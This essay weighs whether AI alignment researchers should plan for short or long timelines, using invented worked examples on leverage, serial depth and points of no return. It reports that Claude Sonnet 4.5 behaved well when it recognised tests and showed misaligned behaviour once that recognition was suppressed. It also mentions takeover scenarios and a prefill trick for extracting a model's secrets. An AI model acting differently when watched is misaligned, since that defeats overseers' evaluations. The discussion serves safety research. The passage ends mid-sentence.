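# Should alignment researchers plan for long AI timelines because their work counts for more there?

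## Timelines, leverage and research that matures slowly

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many alignment researchers worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. They want their methods ready before transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, but informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Some methods might take two years to develop and others fifteen. Since about 2014, researchers have debated how to divide effort between fast and slow work without knowing the deadline. In particular, they dispute whether work that can only help if transformative AI arrives late deserves more weight than the probability of late arrival alone would give it.

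Suppose a researcher in late 2026 has two offers. One is a two-year project to build and test monitors that detect when present language models try to deceive their operators. The other is a fifteen-year theoretical programme on how to specify goals for an agent far more capable than its designers. It would produce nothing usable before it ended in 2041. She would be equally good at both. Her choice depends on when transformative AI arrives and on how much each project would help at each possible date.

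AI timelines are a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Short timelines here mean arrival within about five years, and long timelines mean arrival more than about ten years away. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *Broad Timelines* that before ChatGPT, "short" meant something like ten to twenty years. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) counted anything within two decades as "soon", so a fifteen-year programme begun that year would have finished within that period.

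The threshold is vague. Ord places it roughly where AI could take over if it were misaligned, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these milestones could come years apart and that people would argue about whether AI had passed them. Ord replied that a more precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to what planners care about, the date by which their work has to be done.

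### Research that takes a decade or more

Slow-maturing research takes many years of successive steps to produce anything usable. A moonshot is a slow-maturing programme with a low chance of a very large payoff.

Agent foundations is the standard example of research that matures slowly. Its researchers ask in mathematical terms what an agent is, how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and what it would mean for one agent to share another's goals. The work is slow because they are still looking for the right definitions, and a theorem about the wrong definition may be worth very little. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) gives agent foundations and decision theory as his main examples of work with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades" by human effort.

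Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents as a basis for alignment, is an example of research that builds in successive steps. In a March 2021 podcast interview (Filan, 2021), she explained infra-Bayesianism, a framework for learners in a world that matches none of the hypotheses they can represent. A year later, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), she described a second theory built on that framework. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) then sketched a hypothetical alignment protocol that rests on the second theory. Meanwhile, the framework itself still needed work. In May 2024, more than three years after the first interview, Kosoy published a thesis with performance guarantees for one simple family of learning problems. She saw its main significance partly in "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism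 is a viable approach". Her list of publications includes a further paper on such guarantees from April 2025.

A programme like this has serial depth, meaning that researchers must take some steps one after another, and adding people cannot shorten that sequence. But this explains only part of the delay. According to the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are also more open problems ready for work than competent researchers to take them on, so more people would speed up this particular programme somewhat.

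Reverse-engineering neural networks is a less clear case, because only the most ambitious version belongs with the moonshots. That version aims for a complete account of the algorithm a trained network has learned, much as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have to find the right units of description, work out how a very large number of them interact, and then check that the account leaves out nothing dangerous. More modest work on the insides of language models can be useful much sooner, and Nesov counts interpretability among the research with plausible short-term uses.

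### Probability times leverage

The second thing the researcher needs is leverage: the expected good done by a unit of work, given that a particular timeline is the true one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, keeps this quantity apart from the probability of the timeline. The value of a piece of work is then the sum, over all arrival dates, of the probability of each date times the leverage of the work at that date:

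value = p(date 1) × leverage(date 1) + p(date 2) × leverage(date 2) + …

Suppose the researcher considers only two dates, 2030 with 60% probability and 2045 with 40%. She scores each plan by the good it would do at each date, in arbitrary units. She adds a third plan, a narrower version of the theory that would produce some testable tools by 2029. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Good done if AI arrives in 2030 (60%) | Good done if AI arrives in 2045 (40%) | Expected good |
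|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Fifteen-year programme | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Narrower theory with early tools | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

Of her two original offers, the fifteen-year programme comes out ahead, although it is useless if the likelier date is right. The margin is thin, and the two-year project becomes the better choice if she lowers the probability of 2045 below 37.5%.

The same reasoning applies to a whole field dividing up its researchers. Suppose that work aimed at 2030 helps only if AI arrives in 2030, and work aimed at 2045 helps only if AI arrives in 2045. Suppose also that, if AI arrives at the targeted date, each doubling of effort does three times as much good for the 2045 work as for the 2030 work. When gains come per doubling, the benefit of adding one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. The best split therefore gives each date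 a share of researchers proportional to its probability times its gain per doubling. That product is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 2030 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for 2045, so 2045 gets two thirds of the researchers despite being less likely.

This arithmetic does not in itself favour late dates. If the early date were the unlikely one and had the higher leverage, it would get the larger share, which is the possibility Cotton-Barratt had in mind. The debate is therefore mostly about why leverage differs between dates. One factor is neglectedness, or how little total effort a problem receives before its deadline. An early deadline leaves other people less time to contribute, so each extra unit of work adds more. Another is nearsightedness, Ord's word in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project for the loss of value in work aimed at distant events, whose shape is hard to foresee. Both tend to raise the leverage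 of work aimed at early dates. Serial depth can reduce that leverage to zero, since a programme that needs fifteen years of consecutive steps cannot help with a deadline five years away. The speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, also matters because a fast takeoff leaves people little time to react.

If the researcher picks the programme on these grounds, she should still forecast, and bet, that 2030 is likelier. She also shouldn't act as if 2045 were certain. She would take the full programme if she were certain of 2045, and the two-year project if she were certain of 2030, but the narrower theory is the best of the three plans on the odds she actually believes.

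Researchers can rightly ignore a scenario in which they have no leverage, because it adds nothing to the sum whatever its probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave an example in the thread under his 2020 question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He felt justified in acting as if no black hole were heading for Earth, because he could do nothing about one. He suspected that something similar held, to a lesser extent, for worlds without "warning shots", meaning early AI accidents that people survive and learn from. If the chance of success were 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, he thought he would probably do more good by focusing on worlds that have them.

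That last step needs an assumption, because a low chance of success does not by itself mean low leverage. A common choice is the logistic success curve, an S-shaped relation between effort and chance of success that is flat where success is very unlikely or nearly assured and steepest at even odds. On this curve, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the present chance of success. An extra unit of work therefore adds about nine times as much at 10% as at 1%. This is a large discount on worlds where success is less likely, but it is far smaller than the discount for the black hole.

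### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is the point of no return, rather than the arrival of transformative AI, the deadline used so far. The point of no return is the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and it may come years before transformative AI arrives.

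Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a laboratory has confined a superhuman agent that nobody knows how to align, other developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The outcome is settled even if the conquest takes years. In another, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep them out of positions of power. The third needs only AI that is good at persuasion. Public debate becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously, or the community of people working on the problem falls apart. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published by the Center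 on Long-Term Risk, he argued that the point could well come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster than usual, in which case nobody could foresee it from economic statistics.

The researcher's programme ends in 2041. If by 2040 it is already too late to influence the decisions that matter, the 6 in her table becomes a 0, even if AI doesn't arrive until 2045. The two-year project could also finish too late, since it ends in 2028 and the point of no return for a 2030 arrival might fall before that. The formula should therefore use the dates when influence ends, which for most people will be earlier than the arrival dates they usually quote.

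### How the question arose

In 2014, Ord argued that most specialist research on AI risk was better left until the danger was closer. Cotton-Barratt added in 2015 that scenarios in which AI arrived early, though improbable, might still deserve more effort than they received. On 5 November 2020, Kokotajlo asked more generally which considerations, apart from the probabilities themselves, should tilt people towards planning for short or long timelines. His own timelines had been getting shorter, and he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities.

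The answers differed. One respondent compared the world to a chaotic system, in which a small push can have a large effect given enough time but nobody can calculate which push to make. The respondent concluded that people who plan for the long run should gather general resources, above all knowledge. Another answer treated the risk of wars, catastrophes and a collapse of public reasoning as a discount rate, since any of them might remove people's influence before transformative AI arrives. This favours short timelines. A further answer suggested that neglectedness might be high under both short and long timelines, because a very late arrival could follow an "AI winter" that had discredited the whole subject. Money seemed a weak reason to favour long timelines. Knowledge seemed to favour neither, because people will know more later, but if AI is close they already know more about what it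 will look like.

Kokotajlo leaned towards giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, largely because he expected to have more influence if AI came soon. He had far closer links to American AI researchers than to Chinese ones, and he thought AI was more likely to come from Asia the longer it took. His main critic in the thread replied that one person's influence depends very little on their country's total influence, just as one person's income depends very little on GDP. Kokotajlo also expected takeoff to be faster if AI came later, since more computing hardware would already be available to exploit any new insight. Forethought's 2026 note instead assumes that takeoff will probably be slower if AI comes later. People still disagree about this, and much of the disagreement over leverage follows from it.

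The debate picked up again in 2026. In January, Forethought published its note disputing the common belief that short timelines clearly offer more leverage. Ord's essay followed on 18 March and drew a long reply arguing that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney observed that people had paid far more attention to how likely different timelines are than to how much impact they could have in each. Ord made his case again in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July.

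Some people think researchers should act as if timelines are long, because slow work can succeed only if they are, and little can be done if AI arrives soon. Others would prioritise short timelines because they think AI is more likely to arrive early, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous and we would be less prepared for it. Ord would spread work across the whole range of credible dates and deliberately include slow projects. Nesov thinks slow research keeps its value even if AI comes soon, through handoff, which means passing unfinished research to AI systems that can continue it. On his view, the researcher could reasonably start her fifteen-year programme with only four years left to work on it.

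## The case for acting as if timelines are long

The argument for choosing the fifteen-year programme runs as follows:

1. Some valuable research cannot mature before a certain date, however many people join it.
2. Such research pays off only if transformative AI arrives after that date.
3. If AI arrives earlier, little that this researcher does will change the outcome.
4. She should therefore choose her work by the good it does in worlds where AI arrives late.

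The claim that some research can't mature early means that its steps take a minimum amount of time. Anyone who concludes that such research is useful only if AI arrives late must also assume that a half-finished theory is worth nothing and that nobody will be able to finish it once AI arrives. Nesov disputes the second assumption because he expects AI systems to continue such work.

A researcher might be able to do little if AI arrives early for either of two reasons. Alignment might be so hard that nobody could solve it by 2030, or some people could make a difference by then but she couldn't, say because she is a pure mathematician who has never trained a language model. The researcher in the example is equally good at both projects, so only the first reason can apply to her. The conclusion also assumes that AI has a reasonable probability of arriving late and that her programme would do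 real good if it did.

The argument can work even if she has some influence over early worlds. In the earlier table, with 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2045, the full programme scored 2.4 and lost to the narrower theory with early tools, which scored 2.8. If she decides that the table overstates what any plan could achieve by 2030, she can multiply every score in that column by a factor f. The programme still scores 2.4, because its 2030 score was already zero, while the narrower theory now scores 1.6 + 1.2f. The programme becomes the best of the three plans once f falls below two thirds. If she put 90% on 2030 instead, f would have to fall below one ninth. The more confident she is that AI will arrive early, the less she must be able to achieve in that case for the argument to work.

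### How Ord weighed early and late work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, based on a then-recent survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050.

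His reason for leaving research until later was nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will matter. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the most important risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have depended less on luck if she had waited.

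Several effects instead favour early work. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill, influence or organisation that need little upkeep, such as those from a degree taken at the start of a career. Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money that earns a few per cent a year after inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought that an early hour of recruiting could well bring in a hundred hours later, though the returns would level off once a movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or fall apart.

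He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could quite plausibly be worth ten times as much. If both guesses compare early work with late work, then the value of growth relative to research was a hundred times higher in 2014 than it would be near the deadline. Much smaller numbers would support the same advice, which is to build the field and set its course first, then gather flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist technical work until last.

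Ord made exceptions for early research that helps with these other tasks. Such research may show whether a risk is credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, or keep donors and recruits interested. A commenter replying in 2014 made the last point more strongly, arguing that a movement needs something to gather around and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk about research. These arguments support a modest amount of early research, chosen partly for what it teaches and whom it attracts, but they give little support to developing a theory that nobody can use until 2041.

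So a researcher who cared mainly about late arrival and followed this essay would probably turn down the fifteen-year programme. She would teach, recruit and try to work out which problems matter, and leave the theory to a larger and better-informed field in the 2030s. People were still reading the essay this year. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked there whether people should have put more into community growth over the past decade at the expense of research. One respondent leaned towards growth, arguing that big problems demanded more talent and power than the community had.

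### Why the moonshot needs serial depth

Serial depth is the one consideration in the essay that directly favours starting deep research early. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. If avoiding a risk takes a long sequence of new and difficult research, people may have to start well in advance, because many researchers who all start near the end will get in each other's way.

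A simple model shows how much turns on this. Suppose a programme contains S years of steps that researchers must take in order and P person-years of work that they can share out. With n people, it takes

time = S + P/n

If a programme would take one person fifteen years and all the work can be shared, fifteen people can finish it in one year, and a field preparing for 2045 could leave it until 2044. By then the field would have more people, and they would know far better what kind of AI they were dealing with. But if twelve of the fifteen years are serial, fifteen people still need 12.2 years, so the field has to start by 2032. Even a thousand people would save only about ten weeks more. Without serial depth, nearsightedness and growth are both reasons for the researcher to wait, and there is little case for starting a moonshot now.

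Ord called serial depth "the factor that I am least certain of here". He saw that researchers shouldn't leave all their work until the final year, but he couldn't tell how early it had to start. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, far less than the chain of sequential work that a fifteen-year programme assumes.

Some people had already argued that alignment was unusually serial. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that unfriendly AI probably "parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research" than friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably serves human interests. He thought developers could cobble together unfriendly AI from many separately built pieces, whereas friendly AI would depend more on mathematics and on a succession of insights. If so, anything that sped up both kinds of research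 would help unfriendly AI more. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the post, quotes him as preferring worlds where the default deadline is 2055 to those where it is 2035.

One reply to Yudkowsky granted his other assumptions but argued that economic growth should make work within any one field less parallel, which would give a relative advantage to projects that parallelise badly. According to an answer posted under the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, seemed to reject the premise that alignment is more serial than the rest of AI research in a podcast interview. Even if Yudkowsky is right about that premise, it doesn't follow that alignment needs a fifteen-year programme, because it could be more serial and still need only five years of consecutive steps.

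The best evidence for long chains comes from researchers who describe the order of their own work. John Wentworth, who has published posts on his alignment plan since 2021, studies natural abstraction, the question of which features of an environment many different kinds of mind would use as concepts. In *The Plan* (2023), he could think of only two parts of the work that other people could take on in parallel. One was part of corrigibility, roughly the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. The other was applying singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to neural networks. He thought most other useful work had to wait for progress on abstraction. But this is one researcher's view of his own approach, and Kosoy's agenda, as noted earlier, has more open problems than people able to work on them.

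### Theorists on their own bets

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has argued most explicitly for betting on long timelines. He spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the description of the podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he wrote, "If AGI comes in five years, everyone dies." By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that transforms the world the way humans do, by working out how to work things out. He concluded that most people trying to solve alignment should be open to ideas that would probably help only in twenty years. He argued that many of them could do nothing about AGI arriving within five years, and should work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years instead of worrying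 about it.

Benson-Tilsen's reasoning uses both the claim about the world and the claim about the person, but he also expected AGI to take a long time. In 2023 he gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He called these numbers little better than guesses. He expected a long wait because he thought AGI needed a series of deep ideas that extra researchers could barely speed up. A researcher who shares his estimates can plan for late arrival because she expects it, without arguing that her work counts for more if AGI arrives late.

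His 2026 *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* responds to readers who expect AI much sooner. Reprogenetics is the genetic engineering of human embryos or reproductive cells. He hopes it will produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment or find some other way out. More staff can't shorten the fifteen to twenty years the children need to grow up, and he accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI came within fifteen years.

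His reply to these readers assumes that if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has a constant chance h of arriving each year. The chance that there is still no AGI after t years is then (1 − h)^t. The benefit of a plan that makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 is the chance that AGI arrives between those years, (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50. He calculated this for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds a yearly chance of 20% and a plan that makes the world safe in year 15 instead of year 25.

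| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | Benefit of safety in year 40, not 50 | Benefit of safety in year 15, not 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2 percentage points | 18.6 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0 percentage point | 13.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |

Cutting the risk of extinction by a percentage point would be an enormous achievement, so he has a good reply to people who think a median of seven years makes slow work pointless. For the slowest plans, though, the reply depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance. Doubling that chance from 10% to 20% moves the median by only three and a half years, but it cuts the benefit in the forty-year column by a factor of about eighty. The benefit there depends on how much probability someone puts on very late arrival, and their median is a poor guide to that.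 The benefit in the fifteen-year column falls much less. All these figures also assume a plan that certainly works and changes the date by a full decade, and one researcher's contribution would be a small fraction of that.

Benson-Tilsen no longer makes this bet on alignment theory. He regrets that he spent his time a decade ago struggling with alignment instead of starting work on increasing human intelligence, and he doubts that people with current levels of intelligence can solve alignment in fifteen years or even fifty. This doubt is a problem for his 2023 argument, because if alignment is so hard that five years of work are hopeless, fifteen years may not be enough either. The argument works best for someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve in five years but manageable in fifteen, and it is not obvious why its difficulty should fall in that range.

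Wentworth's programme looks like the same bet, but he defends it differently. In the first version of *The Plan*, from 2021, he denied having very long timelines and gave a median of ten to fifteen years. He said timelines would matter little to his strategy until they fell to about 18–24 months, the time he allowed for building something from what he understood by then. He expected partial progress on the foundations to do more good than anything else he could work on. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months on methods for extracting abstractions and then applied them to interpretability. He therefore rejects the premise that his research is useful only if he finishes it. In the researcher's table, his work is closer to the narrower theory with early tools than to the fifteen-year programme.

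He has kept to this position. In *The Plan* (2025), he wrote that he and his collaborator David Lorell would stay with foundational work "until very late in the game" even if timelines were short. They would hand some research to AI systems, but people would still need to understand enough to tell real progress from rubbish.

The later the partial results arrive, the more the programme depends on long timelines, and they have come more slowly than Wentworth hoped. In 2021 he expected that within about five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. Those five years are nearly up. By the end of 2025 he and Lorell had what they considered the first rigorous foothold on natural abstraction, a theory of the information that many parts of a system share. They described the search for the next foothold as wide open. One commenter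 on the 2025 update doubted that even the existing theory was much progress, though he hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024.

Other theorists may not be making this bet, since some reasons to study foundations don't depend on timelines. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* presents her agenda as a response to the need for more theory to make AI safe and reliable at scale, which someone could believe on any timeline. Richard Ngo, who used to work on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI, now studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones. The research training programme MATS lists his field as agent foundations. We can't infer from his choice of a foundational subject when he expects AI to arrive.

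### Ignoring short timelines or discounting them

Under the strong version of the argument, the researcher should ignore short timelines altogether. This is right only if all her options would do about equally little good if AI arrives early, including options outside alignment research, such as campaigning, advising governments or giving money to better-placed people. Benson-Tilsen himself calls working towards a pause or ban on AGI a top priority. A pause would delay AI's arrival, so anyone who can help bring one about can do some good even if AI would otherwise arrive early. It would also give slow research more time, and he argues that a pause would be wasted if nobody used it to make progress on a lasting solution.

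The strong version is easier to defend for particular people. Someone with no aptitude for quick experimental work and no influence over companies or governments may have nothing to offer by 2030. But her situation is no guide to what her colleagues should do, and it may change if she can learn to do useful experiments in a year. Someone who merely thinks success is unlikely if AI arrives early has a weaker case, because on the logistic success curve her extra work would still have some value in that scenario.

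Under the weak version of the argument, a researcher whose work would do more good if AI arrives late than if it arrives early should give long timelines more weight than their probability, while still taking short ones into account. Benson-Tilsen calls very short timelines "pretty intractable", but he adds that people should still try and that the difficulty is one consideration in setting priorities. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post about forecasts based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, makes a similar case. The writer is terrified that AGI might arrive by around 2030, but argues that people who treat this as nearly certain lose a lot if it arrives around 2040 or later. They may look foolish for raising a false alarm, and they may neglect to build careers or gain influence in slow-moving institutions.

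Benson-Tilsen has another argument for the weak version, which applies even if everyone correctly believes that AI will probably arrive soon. Suppose a hundred funders share that belief, and each pays for the few projects at the top of its list without checking what the others are doing. Projects that would help within ten years get all the money, and a project that would help in thirty gets none, although the funders would have given it some if they had coordinated. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and the funders see no good ones to support.

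How far the weak version should move a field depends on how likely late arrival is and how much more good the work does there. The earlier rule for dividing researchers gives each date a share proportional to its probability times its gain per doubling of effort. If researchers put only a 10% probability on late arrival but think each doubling does three times as much good there, late arrival gets 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or a quarter of the researchers. In a field of 400, 100 people would prepare for late arrival.

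## The case for putting short timelines first

That allocation was based on the assumption that each doubling of effort does three times as much good if AI arrives late. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks effort counts for more if AI arrives early. In a March 2026 reply to *Broad Timelines*, he agreed with Ord that people should plan around a wide range of dates, but argued that most people, or at least those who do most of the field's work after adjusting for quality, should focus on short timelines.

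He put about 25% on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. This milestone could come before transformative AI, but people planning around the point of no return might reasonably treat it as their deadline. His estimates have moved quickly. That spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he put full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

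Even probabilities this high aren't enough to put short timelines first. The researcher with two offers gave 60% to arrival in 2030. At even odds between 2030 and 2045, her two-year project would score 2.0, while the fifteen-year programme and the narrower theory would both score 3.0. Greenblatt's conclusion holds only if quick work does more good than she assumed in her table. He argues that work has more leverage if AI arrives early, and that work aimed at an early date tends to stay useful if AI arrives late.

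### Why early arrival might offer more leverage

Besides neglectedness, Greenblatt argues that it is easier to aim work at an early date because less will have changed by then. Someone preparing for 2029 can guess that the dangerous systems will descend from today's language models and that companies she can already name will build them. Delaney points out that if AI instead comes from a different technology after a long AI winter, it is much less clear what anyone should do now. Ord's worry about nearsightedness led him to postpone research on a distant danger, but it gives someone who expects the danger in three years little reason to wait.

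Greenblatt also thinks that short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. On the logistic success curve, a little extra effort then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the early case and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the late one, so it does about 2.3 times as much good if AI arrives early. But if the chances were 10% and 50%, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.25, and extra effort would do more good if AI arrived late. He acknowledges that this part of his case is sensitive to his views on risk.

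His remaining reason is psychological. He expects people to do better work in "near mode", when they think about concrete and imminent events, than when they think about distant and abstract ones. He cites no evidence for this, but Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an experience consistent with it. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people might understand. The team judged its progress largely by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity, and later felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the tools would do what it wanted.

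They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these parts would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. They then gave the tools a lower priority. This is good evidence for testing ideas on real tasks, but a researcher preparing for 2045 can do that too.

Richard Ngo, commenting on the team's post, thought that working to near deadlines would create a sense of scarcity and steer people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, since rare discoveries could matter disproportionately, but nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure how much they matter.

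How much extra leverage early work needs to get more than half of the researchers depends on the probability of short timelines. Greenblatt puts 50% on the next five years, so under the earlier rule for dividing a field, any advantage is enough. For someone who put only 25% on those years, each doubling of researchers would have to do more than three times as much good on short timelines as on longer ones. Even with Greenblatt's probabilities, if early work had twice the leverage, a third of the field would still prepare for later dates.

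Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a counterargument about work on making the future better once people have avoided takeover. The argument is that much of the field's effort might need to go to such work, and that this work might count for more on long timelines. He doubts both claims but is very unsure.

### The firefighting argument

In an argument he calls "firefighting", Delaney gives people who think the overall risk is low a reason to focus on early dates. If AI will probably go well, it may go badly mostly in cases where it arrives unusually soon and catches everyone unprepared. In his illustration, the median catastrophe comes at about the 20th percentile of arrival dates.

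This example divides someone's timelines into five periods, each with a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives during it. The table gives invented risks of catastrophe for two people, one who thinks the overall risk is 10% and one who thinks it is 80%.

| Period of arrival | Risk if AI arrives then (optimist) | Share of all catastrophes (optimist) | Risk if AI arrives then (pessimist) | Share of all catastrophes (pessimist) |
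|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest fifth | 30% | 60% | 96% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 10% | 20% | 88% | 22% |
| Third fifth | 5% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 3% | 6% | 72% | 18% |
| Latest fifth | 2% | 4% | 64% | 16% |

The optimist and the pessimist both think early arrival is more dangerous. But for the optimist, the earliest fifth of arrival dates accounts for 60% of the risk of catastrophe, and half the risk falls before about the 17th percentile. For the pessimist, half the risk falls before about the 44th percentile, which is close to the median arrival date.

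Whatever numbers she chose, the pessimist couldn't get the optimist's result that most catastrophes happen when AI arrives in the earliest fifth of timelines. AI arrives that early only 20% of the time, so those cases can contribute at most 20 percentage points of risk, which is most of the total only if the overall risk is below 40%. The optimist also has to believe that the danger falls steeply as people get more time to prepare. If the risk were 10% in every period, the earliest fifth would account for only a fifth of the catastrophes.

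The researcher's choice depends on how many catastrophes her work would prevent, not only on how many there are in each period. Suppose quick work would prevent 1% of catastrophes at any date, while slow work would prevent none in the earliest fifth. On the optimist's numbers, slow work has to prevent more than 2.5% of the later catastrophes to do better overall. On the pessimist's numbers, it needs to prevent only about 1.3%. Firefighting therefore raises the standard that a slow programme has to meet, but doesn't rule it out.

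Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger overall, and suggests planning for something like the 30th percentile of one's timelines. He calls this very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh their effect at every possible date. Greenblatt's March probabilities put the 30th percentile for full automation of AI research about three years away, in spring 2029. A two-year project starting in late 2026 would finish a few months before then.

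### Influence at today's leading developers

Safety researchers already work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and they can sometimes change what those companies know about a model before its release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its existing alignment tests unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity. Misaligned behaviour then appeared roughly 8% of the time.

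The Google DeepMind team has similar access to its company's models. Its members searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some signs that the model recognised tests. The company's safety report briefly discussed these signs. Few outsiders could have done this, because they wouldn't have had the transcripts.

Such access is worth most if the same companies still lead when AI becomes dangerous. If they had a 10% chance each year of losing the lead for good, they would have a 73% chance of still leading after three years, but only 21% after fifteen. Delaney adds that on longer timelines the geopolitical balance is harder to predict and autocracies, notably China, may be more likely to lead AI development.

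The same argument can favour planning for long timelines for people whose influence is still growing. Delaney notes that many people in the field are quite junior and would be more senior if AI arrived later. He thinks employees of frontier developers and people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines, even if everyone agreed about the probabilities. Access also has limits. Lindsey's team could show Anthropic that its tests were misleading, but it is easier to find a problem than to persuade a company to delay a product because of it.

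### How well work transfers between timelines

Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is usually less useful if it arrives early. If so, a researcher who prepares for 2030 loses less if AI arrives in 2045 than one who prepares for 2045 loses if it arrives in 2030. The strength of the claim differs across regulation, recruitment and technical research.

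Regulation can help whether timelines are short or long. An American law that made AI companies test their models and report serious accidents could start to help within a year or two, and would still bind them in 2040 unless Congress repealed it. Delaney considers work on US government policy relevant to almost every timeline, and work on policy in China and in middle powers more relevant to medium and long ones. An international agreement that needs a decade of negotiation would do little good by 2030. Laws can also go out of date, especially if they define dangerous systems by the methods developers use today.

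Recruitment only partly fits the claim. A three-month course that moves experienced engineers into safety research could help by 2029, and its graduates could still be working in 2040. Outreach to school pupils would achieve almost nothing by 2029, but a field that ran only short courses would be poorly prepared if AI arrived late. Delaney notes that some kinds of community building take many years and can't be rushed at the end, which limits the option value of starting with short timelines.

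The claim is weakest for technical research, because a new kind of AI could make methods built for present systems useless. Researchers now learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If later systems reason in vectors of numbers instead of words, researchers may have nothing to read. The Google DeepMind team thinks detecting deception in such systems is extremely important, but is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively yet.

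Methods can also fail even if the technology doesn't change. One way to extract a model's secrets is to write the opening of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A commenter on the team's post expected this to work less well as models became more capable and learned to look out for it.

The researcher's two-year monitoring project has this weakness. Suppose her monitors would be as useful in 2045 as in 2030 if AI still resembled today's language models, and useless otherwise. Let q be the chance that AI arriving in 2045 would be of a new kind. With her original odds, the project's expected score is

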